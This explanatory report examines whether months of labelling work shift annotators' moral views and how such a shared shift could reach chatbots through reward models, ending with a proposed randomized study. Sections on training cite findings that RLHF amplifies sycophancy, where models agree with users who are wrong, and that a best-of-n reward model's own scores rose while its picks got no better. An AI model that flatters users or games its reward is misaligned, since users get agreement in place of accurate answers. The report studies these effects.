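A reason supports a view, as evidence that a joke humiliates people supports calling it harmful. But a view can also be caused by something that doesn't support it. For example, an act seems milder to people who have read about it before, even though they learn nothing new about it from the second reading.

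Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A rater who no longer thinks a joke is cruel and labels it acceptable is still using her own values, though not the ones she started with. The argument works only if the developers wanted her earlier values, or at least values that the work had not produced.

### What developers want from annotators

Whether they wanted that depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three.

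The first is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A good annotator answers as the designers would, and the designers are free to overrule a label they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 project this way, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences".

The second is evidence, where annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's belief, such as whether most people find a word offensive. Designers who disagree with a label then have some reason to reconsider. Coyne's main example is a 2022 Anthropic project that let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not remove people for disagreeing.

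In the third, authority, the annotators' decision counts because of who they are, even if they are no more likely than the designers to be right. A single annotator has no such authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Jury learning, a 2022 method, comes close because it makes the developer choose openly which groups of annotators should decide a label, and in what proportions.

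The first premise is therefore false for extension, where the annotator's own values are mostly a nuisance. It is true for authority and for evidence about what a community believes. For evidence about facts, an annotator's values matter only if they affect what the annotator notices, such as who a joke might hurt.

Annotators often don't know which role they have. OpenAI's contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, they could have taken this as an instruction to apply company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. It would have been clearer to ask which answer best fits company policy, or whether most people would find an answer offensive.

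### Causes that are not reasons

The second premise is plausible but unproven, because none of the studies described so far followed annotators' moral views over months of work.

The third premise is true of some changes and false of others. Repetition is not a reason to change a moral view, and neither is having had to pick one of two equally good answers. But annotators also read arguments and first-hand accounts, which can be excellent reasons.

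A moral view doesn't always get worse when something other than a reason changes it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites a list of things that change people's preferences, including habit, conditioning, social influence and growing older. None of these is a reason, yet few people would say that growing up corrupts a child's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contrasts learning and reasoning with changes such as drift, which leave a person's preferences no better informed or more rational than before. Such changes may not leave preferences worse informed either, so calling them bad requires a further test.

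### Four tests and three annotators

There are at least four candidates. A change might be bad if:

- its cause is not a reason;
- the person's earlier self would reject it on reflection;
- the person's later self would disown it on learning the cause;
- it fades once the work stops.

Three invented annotators help to compare corrupted and improved views. A moderator has read so many posts mocking disabled people that they no longer make her angry, and she now thinks such mockery is less wrong than she used to. A rater used to think a slur for disabled people was a harmless insult, but after reading hundreds of messages from people who had been called it, he thinks using it is wrong. Another rater used to find jokes about disabled people cruel, but her company's guideline allows most of them, and after a year of justifying labels under it, she thinks they are fine.

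The first test gives clear results for two of these cases. The moderator's change is bad because she became numb without learning anything about mockery. The rater who read about the slur learned whom it hurts and how, so his change is not bad. The rater with the guideline is a harder case. The arguments she wrote may all be real reasons for her view, but she looked only for arguments on that side because that was her job, so the fact that they all favor her view doesn't support it.

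The second test relies on the earlier self's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears the money will change him, and asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. The moderator might well have said something similar about losing her anger at cruelty.

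But people can also reject a change because they don't yet understand it. The rater who read about the slur might once have called his present view oversensitive. He would probably have accepted it if he could have reflected on all those messages, but by then he would already have been much like his present self. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand, such as what it is like to be a parent. She calls these experiences transformative if they also change what a person cares about. Other philosophers reply that testimony and imagination can teach much of this in advance. Reading about a slur is less drastic than having a child, though the encyclopedia notes that a long relationship can also transform someone through steps that are each trivial.

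The second test is also too strict. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that someone who is happily childless may not endorse the preferences they would have as a parent. If we distrusted every change that the earlier self would not endorse, we would have to distrust many parents' devotion to their children.

Under the third test, the later self decides whether the change was an improvement. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a version of this test for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting healthy dishes first on a menu. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023), their version counts a nudge as legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence and enough time to think clearly.

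But the change itself can produce the approval. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child they don't want. The new parent comes to love the child and, on learning of the manipulation, is glad it happened. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the test may give no single answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy whichever option they chose. The rater with the guideline may be in this position. She is content with her present view, but she might be just as content condemning the jokes if the company had banned them.

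There is some evidence that people seldom disown a change in their views when they learn what caused it. In the experiments with biased AI writing assistants, telling participants about the bias right afterwards did not undo the shift in their opinions. Those participants did not have the unlimited time to reflect that Thaler and Sunstein's test requires, but annotators won't either.

The fourth test comes from cases of temptation. Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once logged on, and after logging off wishes it had been five. Most people would side with the wish for five minutes, partly because the wish for thirty lasts only while the person is logged on. If the moderator's anger returns after a few months in another job, her numbness was probably like the wish for thirty.

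A changed view can last without being right, though. A prejudice picked up at work could last for life, while the rater who read about the slur might slowly forget what he learned. The fourth test also matters more to the annotator than to the developer, because a view that disappears after the annotator leaves has already affected every label made while it lasted.

| Is the change bad if... | Moderator numbed by repetition | Rater who learned why a slur hurts | Rater who absorbed the guideline |
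|---|---|---|---|
| its cause is not a reason? | Yes | No | Partly: real arguments, but for one side |
| the earlier self would reject it? | Yes | Depends on what the earlier self is allowed to learn | Probably |
| the later self would disown it? | Perhaps, if she still values her earlier anger | No | Probably not |
| it fades after the work stops? | Yes, if her anger returns | No, if he remembers | Unknown |

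The tests conflict most in the guideline case, where the rater's earlier self objects and her later self approves. Neither verdict seems decisive, because each self judges by the values in dispute. A more useful test is whether she would have reached the same view if her job had been to defend the opposite guideline. If she would have come to believe that guideline instead, her view depends on the assignment and not on the merits of the jokes. The rater who read about the slur would probably pass this test, since the messages would have described the same hurt under any guideline.

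### Agreeing to a process in advance

Another way to avoid the dispute is to ask people beforehand which ways of changing their minds they would accept. They can answer without knowing what they will end up believing. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes something similar in people who set out to appreciate wine. They can't yet taste what is good about it, but they vaguely sense that there is something to appreciate and choose to learn. A rater who takes a job partly to understand how slurs affect people has made much the same choice.

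Surveys give some evidence that people can judge a process separately from its result. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked Americans whether ways of settling moral disagreements, such as democracy or debate, would lead to good policy. In some questions, the people deciding were described as better educated than today's professors, considering every perspective and wanting the best solution. Respondents tended to agree that the policy would be good, and changing the wording of the question had little effect.

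The separation was only partial, because agreement fell when the process led to the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion, and when the people deciding had different morals or politics. It fell much further when AIs decided, even benevolent ones. The questions were about public policy, so we can only guess that people would judge a change in their own minds the same way. If they did, many annotators would presumably accept being changed by discussions with thoughtful colleagues, fewer would accept it from a company whose politics they distrust, and hardly anyone would choose to be changed by rereading the same insult.

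A developer could instead combine the earlier and later views. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on decisions that change the person who makes them, proposes taking a weighted average of what the person's past, present and future selves value. If a rater scored a joke 70 out of 100 for harm in March and 40 in September, equal weights would give 55. Paul objects that averaging treats one's future self like a stranger. The objection has less force for a developer, who is a third party and already averages different people's judgments. But the developer still has to judge which changes are bad in order to choose the weights. If the rater was merely numb in September, for example, that score should count for little.

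### One change in three roles

The same change in annotators' moral views can help or harm a developer, depending on the annotators' role. Suppose 60% of the public and 60% of a company's new raters think a certain joke about a disabled man is harmful. The company's guideline allows the joke. After six months of applying the guideline, only 35% of the raters still think the joke is harmful, while the public's view hasn't changed. The raters label the joke according to their own views throughout.

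| Role | What the developer wants | New raters | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The company's answer, "acceptable" | 40% give it | 65% give it |
| Evidence about a fact, if the joke does no harm | The correct answer, "acceptable" | 40% give it | 65% give it |
| Evidence about a fact, if the joke does harm | The correct answer, "harmful" | 60% give it | 35% give it |
| Authority | A decision by people who represent the public | Majority says "harmful", like the public | Majority says "acceptable", unlike the public |

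If the goal is to extend the designers' judgment to new cases, the change is useful because the company can rely on its raters without writing a rule for each case. It would then make little sense to complain that the raters think as the designers do.

When labels are used as evidence, a change in the raters' views is either a gain in expertise or an error, and the labels alone don't show which. Raters who learned that disabled listeners mostly enjoy such jokes can now judge them better, but raters who only absorbed the guideline are repeating the company's own opinion. Adding raters wouldn't help in the second case, because they would all be repeating the same source. A company that wants to know what the public thinks can instead ask raters to predict how most people would react, which they may still do well after their own views have changed.

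For authority, the problem is that the raters have become less representative, even if their new view is wiser. They were entitled to decide as a sample of the public, and the public has not spent six months applying the guideline. Representatives may still learn. Voters in deliberative polls also changed their minds, but they heard both sides, so their new views give some indication of what the public might think after doing the same. Raters whom a company has trained to follow its own standard give no such indication. Coyne regards extension and authority as incompatible because choosing annotators who agree with the designers, and correcting those who don't, removes the independence that gave the annotators authority.

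The corruption may lie in how a company describes its labels rather than in the raters. If a company trains raters to apply its guideline and then presents the results as the public's values, it is using the raters to extend its guideline while claiming their authority. Coyne warns that this can shift blame for harmful answers away from the designers, who made most of the decisions.

### Are there any fixed values to corrupt?

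A sceptic could reject the whole argument because people don't have fully formed values to begin with. In experiments that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people chose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate", which means the same thing. People also sometimes pick A over B in a direct choice but give B the higher score on a scale. If people form such preferences only when asked, annotators had no earlier value for labelling to corrupt.

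An annotator who scores the harmfulness of a routine greeting probably has no existing view for the work to change. But Ghafouri and colleagues describe a spectrum from no preference to a genuine one. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time, holds when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes. Many people's opposition to mocking the disabled would meet these conditions, so labeling work that weakened it would change a genuine preference.

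Preferences that people build on the spot can also change for the worse. Suppose a rater knows seven considerations against a joke and three in its favour, and answers according to whichever comes to mind first. She will call the joke harmful 70% of the time. If a year of defending it adds four more considerations in its favour, only 7 of 14 will count against it, and she will call it harmful 50% of the time. Her tendency has shifted even though she never had a fixed verdict, and we can still ask whether the four additions are good reasons and why the work added none on the other side.

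Practice may also turn an unsettled preference into a settled one, which could be an improvement. However, Keswani and colleagues note that tiredness can look the same in the labels.

"Corrupted" is the wrong word for raters who started with no view, because they formed one by doing the work. That is harmless for extension. For authority it could be worse than corruption, since the developer may have taught people what to say while trying to learn what they think.

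### Doesn't every job change people?

Pettigrew gives the example of someone who values independence and dislikes conformity but joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always take on the values of their workplace. People who move to another country often adopt some of its values too. Few people would call the values of police officers or immigrants corrupt on these grounds, so it may seem unfair to single out annotators.

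The objection works against anyone who thinks annotators' values should stay exactly as they were. Adults are entitled to let their work change them, and a rater who becomes more considerate has no reason to want the old view back. But unlike Pettigrew's recruit, annotators mostly don't know what to expect, so they can't really agree to the change. Their employers couldn't tell them much about it, because nobody has measured it.

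The larger difference is in how other people use the resulting views. A police force employs officers to keep order, and their opinions about crime are a side effect. A pollster who wanted to know what the public thinks about crime would be wrong to survey only police officers, however sensible their opinions. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks about jokes makes the same mistake by asking only people who have labelled jokes for years.

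Courts deal with a similar problem by using both judges and jurors. Judges apply the law for decades and improve with experience, while jurors typically serve for one trial and bring a layperson's judgment. A developer could likewise keep experienced raters to apply its guideline and recruit new people whenever it wants to know what the public would decide.

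## How would a shared change in raters reach the trained model?

A developer that keeps experienced raters will train a reward model on their labels. If months of work have made those raters more tolerant of jokes about disability, the reward model could learn their tolerance and pass it on to a chatbot with millions of users. That depends largely on whether the raters changed in the same direction.

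### A shift that does not average out

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparing things in pairs. It gives each answer a value and assumes that a rater's choice between A and B depends on the difference:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Δ is the value of A minus the value of B, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If Δ is 0, half the raters prefer each answer. Training a reward model means finding the answer scores that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

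Suppose a user asks for a joke about a disabled man. Answer A politely declines, and answer B tells the joke. New raters like A slightly better, with Δ = 0.4, so 60% of them prefer it. After six months of applying a lenient guideline, every rater values A less by 0.6, relative to B. Call this shared shift b:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(Δ + b) = σ(0.4 − 0.6) = σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45

The majority now prefers the joke.

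Independent errors, such as misreadings, don't have this effect. If they are equally likely to favour either answer, they bring the split closer to 50–50, but with enough raters the better-liked answer still wins. The shift b is the same for everyone, so hiring more raters doesn't remove it and makes the new verdict more certain. When 45% of raters prefer A, a group of 101 will still choose A by majority about 16% of the time, but a group of 1,001 will do so less than 0.1% of the time.

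Raters' errors can also be partly shared. Two offices may hold separate calibration meetings, so that one becomes a little too strict and the other a little too lenient. Over many offices these errors could average out, but colleagues in the same office partly repeat each other's mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, n raters carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

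effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 raters are equivalent to 100 / 5.95, or about 17, independent raters. A thousand would be equivalent to 19.6, and no number could exceed 20. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling for human evaluations of AI models.

Correlation makes the average less precise, whereas b shifts the average. But a developer that uses only one office can't tell these effects apart, because anything its raters have in common affects every label.

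### Could distress cause a shared shift?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that distress shifts raters' choices in the same direction. They write about raters' condition at work, not their moral views, but a shift from either cause would reach the model in the same way.

Some researchers call a lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control during the work a rater state shift. A shift that affects the recorded choice is a rater state confound, and when raters working under similar conditions share that confound, the result is correlated rater state bias. Distress could reach the labels in two ways. Workers might moderate violent content one week and carry the strain into comparing AI answers the next, in which case their choices should depend on earlier assignments. Or the comparisons themselves might involve abuse or suicide,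 in which case choices should change within a session as disturbing requests accumulate.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressed raters to favour answers that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for such answers grows with their exposure to disturbing content.
- Models trained on their choices give this kind of comfort mainly to users in distress, and rarely in reply to neutral questions.
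- Models trained by different groups of raters differ most on requests related to trauma.
- When a user is in distress, affected models offer more comfort relative to practical advice.
- When a user mentions suicide, for example, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have so far published only a plan for testing these hypotheses. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. Nobody has measured how strongly raters' errors are correlated in RLHF. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, to check whether the proposed measures of comfort work. It couldn't show that distress caused any difference, since a company may simply have trained its model to be warm. Testing the first prediction requires records of individual raters, which companies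 keep private.

### How training can enlarge a small bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate the effect of a modest shift. If distressed raters produce 20% of the labels, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's share of all labels rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will raise the comforting answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's.

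The next training step makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ). If the original model gives each answer half the time, then with λ = 1 the trained model gives the comforting one 53% of the time, the same rate at which the raters choose it. With λ = 0.1, the rate rises to 77%, so a weak penalty lets training amplify the raters' slight preference.

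Experimental evidence supports this last step. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections.

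Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had, producing more agreement on questions where it gave agreement higher scores and less on the others. They did not trace these tendencies to particular raters, though they cite earlier work in which people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

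### Wu's experiments with swapped labels

Wu's experiment on choice blindness showed that raters often accept a swapped answer. Wu also tested how many training labels can be wrong before a reward model performs substantially worse. Wu took 160,800 pairs of AI answers from a public collection, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models on the result. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

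One measure was the reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A fitted curve put the point at which this gap halved at 16% of labels swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Developers more often check accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. In the small model, accuracy hardly changed:

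| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Swapping only 10% of the labels changed the small model's preferred answer in 11% of the test pairs. Many of these changes evidently cancelled out in the accuracy figure, since some made the model agree with the test labels and others made it disagree.

Which labels Wu swapped mattered as much as how many. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap in scores almost eliminated the reward signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest gap left most of it intact.

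Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When the reward model doing the picking had been trained with half the labels swapped, its picks were no better than random. But that reward model's own scores for its picks rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

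Commercial reward models may tolerate more errors than these experiments suggest, because both models tested were small by commercial standards and the larger one was less affected by them. The original labels were also far from perfect, as the annotators had agreed with the researchers who collected the labels only about 63% of the time.

Random swaps are also an imperfect substitute for a change in raters' moral views, because they weaken every preference without favouring any particular one. Wu found that as swaps increased, the reward model became less confident, but not more often confidently wrong. A shared moral shift would instead train the model on a different preference, and its predictions could be quite confident.

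A moral shift would also be concentrated in particular topics. Suppose one comparison in 50 involves a joke about disability, and raters change their verdict on a net 15% of those. Only 0.3% of all labels change, far fewer than in any of Wu's tests, yet the model may start telling jokes it used to decline. Checking accuracy separately for each topic would help detect the shift, but only if the test labels predate it. If the same raters also supply the test labels, the reward model will agree with them and accuracy may not fall.

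Like Wu's most harmful swaps, though, a moral shift mostly affects close calls. In the Bradley-Terry example, a shift of −0.6 reverses the majority on a pair with a difference of 0.4, but on a pair with a difference of 3, it lowers support for the better-liked answer only from 95% to 92%.

### What would strengthen a shift?

Quality checks can spread a shift to raters who don't share it. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), researchers hired annotators to judge Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, applying the guidelines whatever their own opinion. The researchers mixed in 50 control posts and replaced anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right. This check makes sense for researchers who want a guideline applied. But if experienced raters wrote the answers to the control posts, newcomers who judge as the public does could fail.

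Such checks can change how people rate even without pay. On the social network X, volunteers write and rate Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. In September 2022, X began to let volunteers write notes only if their ratings had matched the final result often enough. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings to place volunteers on a majority or minority side. After X's change, the minority's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its remaining members moved closer to the centre. The proportion of the minority's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other volunteers.

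The rule may not explain all of this, because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time and new volunteers were joining. But Alimohammadi and colleagues found that existing volunteers moved further than new ones. Some volunteers may have been predicting the majority's verdict without agreeing with it, but a model trained on their ratings would learn the majority's view either way.

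One proposal is to give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable from their own past behaviour, even if they disagree with the majority. This would protect a consistent minority, but it wouldn't correct a shift that everyone shares. Removing inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, wouldn't correct it either, because raters who have all settled on a new view can still be consistent.

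A reward model can also help enforce old labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes testing raters on questions where an existing reward model is confident. This mostly selects easy cases, where a small shift does little harm. After a large shift, however, the model could be confident in the shifted answer, and raters who held the original view would fail the test.

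The model learns from labels, so experienced raters' influence on it depends on how many labels they produce rather than how many of them there are. Suppose 55% of new raters prefer the polite refusal, compared with 40% of experienced raters. If experienced raters make up a fifth of the workforce and produce a fifth of the labels, 52% of labels favour the refusal. If they work longer hours and produce three-fifths of the labels, only 46% do.

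The trained model may then shift the raters further, because it writes the next answers they compare. If it has learned to tell more jokes about disability, raters will read more of them, and repetition may make the jokes seem milder still. Raters could also become stricter. If the model stops telling cruel jokes, clear examples of harm become rare, and Levari and colleagues' results suggest that raters without feedback would start calling milder jokes harmful.

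The size of this effect depends on how large each round's shift is relative to the last. If an initial shift of −0.1 causes a further −0.05, then −0.025 and so on, the total approaches −0.2. If each round added as much as the last, the total would keep growing. Wu notes that the label experiments don't address this kind of drift, and none of the studies described here measured it in raters.

### What would weaken it?

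Staff turnover should dilute a shift in raters' views, since new raters haven't yet done the work that caused it. The effect will be weaker if the company trains new raters with experienced raters' labels, or if the people who leave are mainly those who disagree with the guideline.

Mixing raters from different offices, countries or companies can also help, unless their views all shift the same way, as they probably will if every office applies the same lenient guideline. The way developers combine the labels matters too. Suppose 30% of raters are disabled and call a joke harmful, while everyone else calls it acceptable. A majority vote records only "acceptable", whereas a reward model trained on the individual labels can learn that 30% objected. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), an analysis of hate speech labels, recommends recruiting annotators from the communities that the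 posts target and keeping their disagreement in the data. It also warns that this work exposes them to abuse of people like themselves, so they need fair pay, support and a real choice about taking part.

### Whose judgments does AI feedback inherit?

An AI evaluator doesn't spend months defending a guideline, so replacing human raters with one could remove the effect that labeling has on raters' views. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says that paid workers help improve its models by choosing between answers and testing the models' safety.

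Raters' choices are one of several influences on a trained model. Anthropic also trains Claude on artificial documents that reflect its constitution, on example answers that follow it, and in various simulated tasks. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to rank possible answers, and these rankings can help train later versions. Developers also commonly grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two main forms of feedback where a program can't check the answer. Developers have used preferences to generate rubrics, so a shift in raters' views could become a written rule.

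AI feedback reflects the judgments of the people who wrote the constitution or rubric, and whatever the evaluating model learned in training. If that training included labels from raters whose views had shifted, the model may interpret "respectful humour" as those raters would. Such a preference could then spread to other models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the answers that Tulu 3 was trained to imitate, and later judged which of Tulu 3's answers were better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias from GPT-4o's training could have reached Tulu 3 without any of the original raters working on it.

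Using one AI evaluator also means that every label shares its biases. At a correlation of 1, the formula for the effective number of raters counts 100 judgments as one. A change to the evaluator can affect all new labels at once. In *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers told an AI judge to reserve its top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Its scores fell on nearly every criterion in one collection of answers and on every criterion in another. An updated version of a judge was slightly more lenient in both collections.

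A change in an automated evaluator is easier to measure than a change in people. A developer that has kept the old evaluator can run both versions on the same answers and compare the scores. It can compare a human rater's views before and after six months on the job only if it recorded them at the start.

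## What study would show whether long labelling work changes values?

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any other study to recording annotators' views before and after a job. In this four-week project in Poland, 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, labelled persuasion techniques in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week.

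On average, the annotators kept 65% of their technique labels. The total number of labels hardly changed (from 1,821 to 1,816), so counting labels alone would not have revealed the changes. In interviews, annotators described spotting manipulation in everyday conversation, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or friends.

Markiewicz and colleagues asked whether such changes came from greater competence, random noise or a changing worldview. They favour competence, partly because AI models trained on the later labels did slightly better. But all 25 people did the same work, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed after four weeks of a different job. Recognising flattery is also not a moral judgment. A study of whether labelling changes moral views would need comparison groups, many more people, a longer period and questions about right and wrong unrelated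 to the task.

### Four groups of new annotators

The study would recruit people who have never worked as annotators and assign them at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Work |
|---|---|
| Strict guideline | Judges whether jokes, insults and AI answers are harmful, under a guideline that forbids most jokes about disability |
| Lenient guideline | Judges the same material under a guideline that allows most of these jokes |
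| Neutral labelling | Checks whether AI answers about travel or cooking follow instructions on length and format |
| Delayed start | Waits six months, for a small retainer, then starts moral labelling |

The first three groups would have the same hours, pay, feedback and number of written explanations. If moral labellers' views change and neutral labellers' views do not, the moral content of the work is the likely cause. A difference between neutral labellers and people still waiting to start would show the effect of having the job, including the income and the hours at a screen. When the delayed group starts work, researchers can also check whether its views change in the same way as the earlier starters' views did.

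Using two guidelines makes the study more informative because a single group of moral labellers might become more tolerant of jokes through either the guideline or the jokes themselves. If annotators under the strict and lenient guidelines read the same jokes, a lasting gap between their views would have to come from the guideline and the work of applying it. The groups would need separate chat rooms and meetings, since annotators can persuade one another, as the moderators in Phoenix did.

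### What to ask, and when

The main measure should be a short set of questions about the subject of the work, such as how wrong it is to mock someone for a disability. Researchers should choose it in advance so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. General moral questionnaires are probably not sensitive enough. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) used one that asks how much considerations such as cruelty, unfairness or disloyalty matter to a person's judgments of right and wrong. It compared 237 Americans' answers from before the pandemic with their answers in spring 2020, and no average score changed by as much as 0.1 standard deviations. If a pandemic has so little effect on these scores, a job is unlikely to have much.

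A general questionnaire is still worth including, in case the work has broader effects. The study should also use four other measures:

- Fresh dilemmas. Each survey describes new situations from ordinary life, such as a wedding guest who imitates the groom's stammer. Different people get the situations in a different order, so that a harsher set in month six can't look like a change in views.
- Costly choices. Participants divide $20 between themselves, a disability charity and an unrelated charity, and the researchers pay out some of these choices for real.
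- Reports from other people. Each participant names a friend or relative, who says how the participant usually reacts to a cruel joke. The researchers don't tell this person which group the participant is in.
- Factual beliefs. Participants estimate, for example, what share of disabled people find such jokes hurtful. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a new belief about the effects of jokes for a new moral view.

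Everyone should answer the first survey before any training, since law students took on their side's view within an hour. Further surveys would follow after one, three, six and twelve months, and three months after a person leaves the job.

The study would need more than two surveys, because researchers can't distinguish real change from random fluctuation using answers from only two points in time (Zaller and Feldman, 1992). Someone who moves from 70 to 60 may have changed their mind or just had an odd day, but an odd day is an unlikely explanation if they also answer 60 on the next three surveys. People also tend to drift back to settled views. In *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, this pattern fitted answers to 183 survey questions better than lasting change did. The survey after annotators leave would show whether they drift back too.

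### Can the surveys themselves change people?

Answering the same questions repeatedly can change people's answers, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. For example, someone asked about jokes about disability may start to think about the subject, discuss it at home and return with firmer opinions.

The Pew Research Center tested whether repeated surveys change people's answers, using its own panel of Americans (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021, *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*). After a survey on news habits in November 2019, it invited 10,855 randomly chosen panellists to six more surveys on the subject and another 1,000 to none. When both groups answered again the next year, 57% of the smaller group said they followed public affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of the larger group. Amaya and colleagues think the larger group answered more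 honestly, because people who trust the researchers feel less need to seem well informed. They found little sign that the surveys had changed what people did or which party they supported.

Results for attitudes are mixed. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, followed an Australian panel over four rounds of the same survey. Answers became less consistent almost as often as they became more consistent, although one theory predicts that repeated questions make people's attitudes clearer and steadier. Across 13 questions where one answer sounds more respectable, people gave that answer slightly more often over time. The Pew researchers inferred the opposite, so it would be unwise to assume that annotators become franker with each survey.

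The main remedy for any change caused by the surveys themselves is to survey every group equally often, so that the change affects all of them. The tuition experiment shows why a comparison group is necessary, because the people who wrote neutral essays became less opposed to higher fees without arguing for them.

That remedy fails if the survey makes people more responsive to the work. To check for this, researchers can use a Solomon four-group design, in which a random part of each group skips the first survey. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed ten studies of this kind. In one, Norwegian pupils trained to teach others about sex, and those who were already sexually active later said whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex:

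| | Long questionnaire beforehand | No questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 70% | 43% |
| Not trained | 51% | 52% |

The training seems to have helped only pupils who had first filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour. But the groups were small, the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year, and most of the other studies found nothing similar. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there was too little good evidence to settle the question. A study of annotators could check for this effect by having a fifth of each group skip the first survey.

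Surveys that resemble the work might also affect the neutral group, because judging dilemmas in a survey is a little like moral labelling. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* gives the example of a trial that encourages people to walk more and gives everyone a pedometer to measure the result. The pedometer makes the comparison group walk more too, so the programme looks less effective than it is. But six half-hour surveys take only three hours, while an annotator who works 29 hours a week spends about 1,500 hours a year on the job.

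### Other false signs of change

People with extreme scores in one survey tend to have less extreme scores in the next, even if their views are the same, because a very high or low score is often partly due to chance. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that because of this effect, called regression to the mean, people who start high usually appear to fall and people who start low appear to rise. A company might mistake this for evidence that labelling makes extremists more moderate. The study can avoid this mistake by comparing randomly assigned groups and adjusting everyone's later score for their first one.

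Selective quitting can shift a group's average rating even when nobody's views change. Suppose 30% of the lenient group strongly object to jokes about disability and rate them 80 out of 100 for wrongness, while the others rate them 60. The group's average is 66. If all the objectors leave and stop answering surveys, the average falls to 60. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a false effect of 0.3 standard deviations, larger than the real effect the study is designed to detect.

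Some participants will inevitably drop out. Vartanova's team lost 29% of participants between surveys, and in *Moral expansiveness short form*, a test of a questionnaire on how widely people extend moral concern, only 54% returned after five weeks. Those who leave can differ from those who stay. According to *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context as predictors*, conscientious people were more likely to keep answering a survey in New Zealand, and less agreeable people were more likely to drop out of one in Sweden. The researchers should therefore pay people for the surveys separately from the job, keep surveying those who quit, and analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to.

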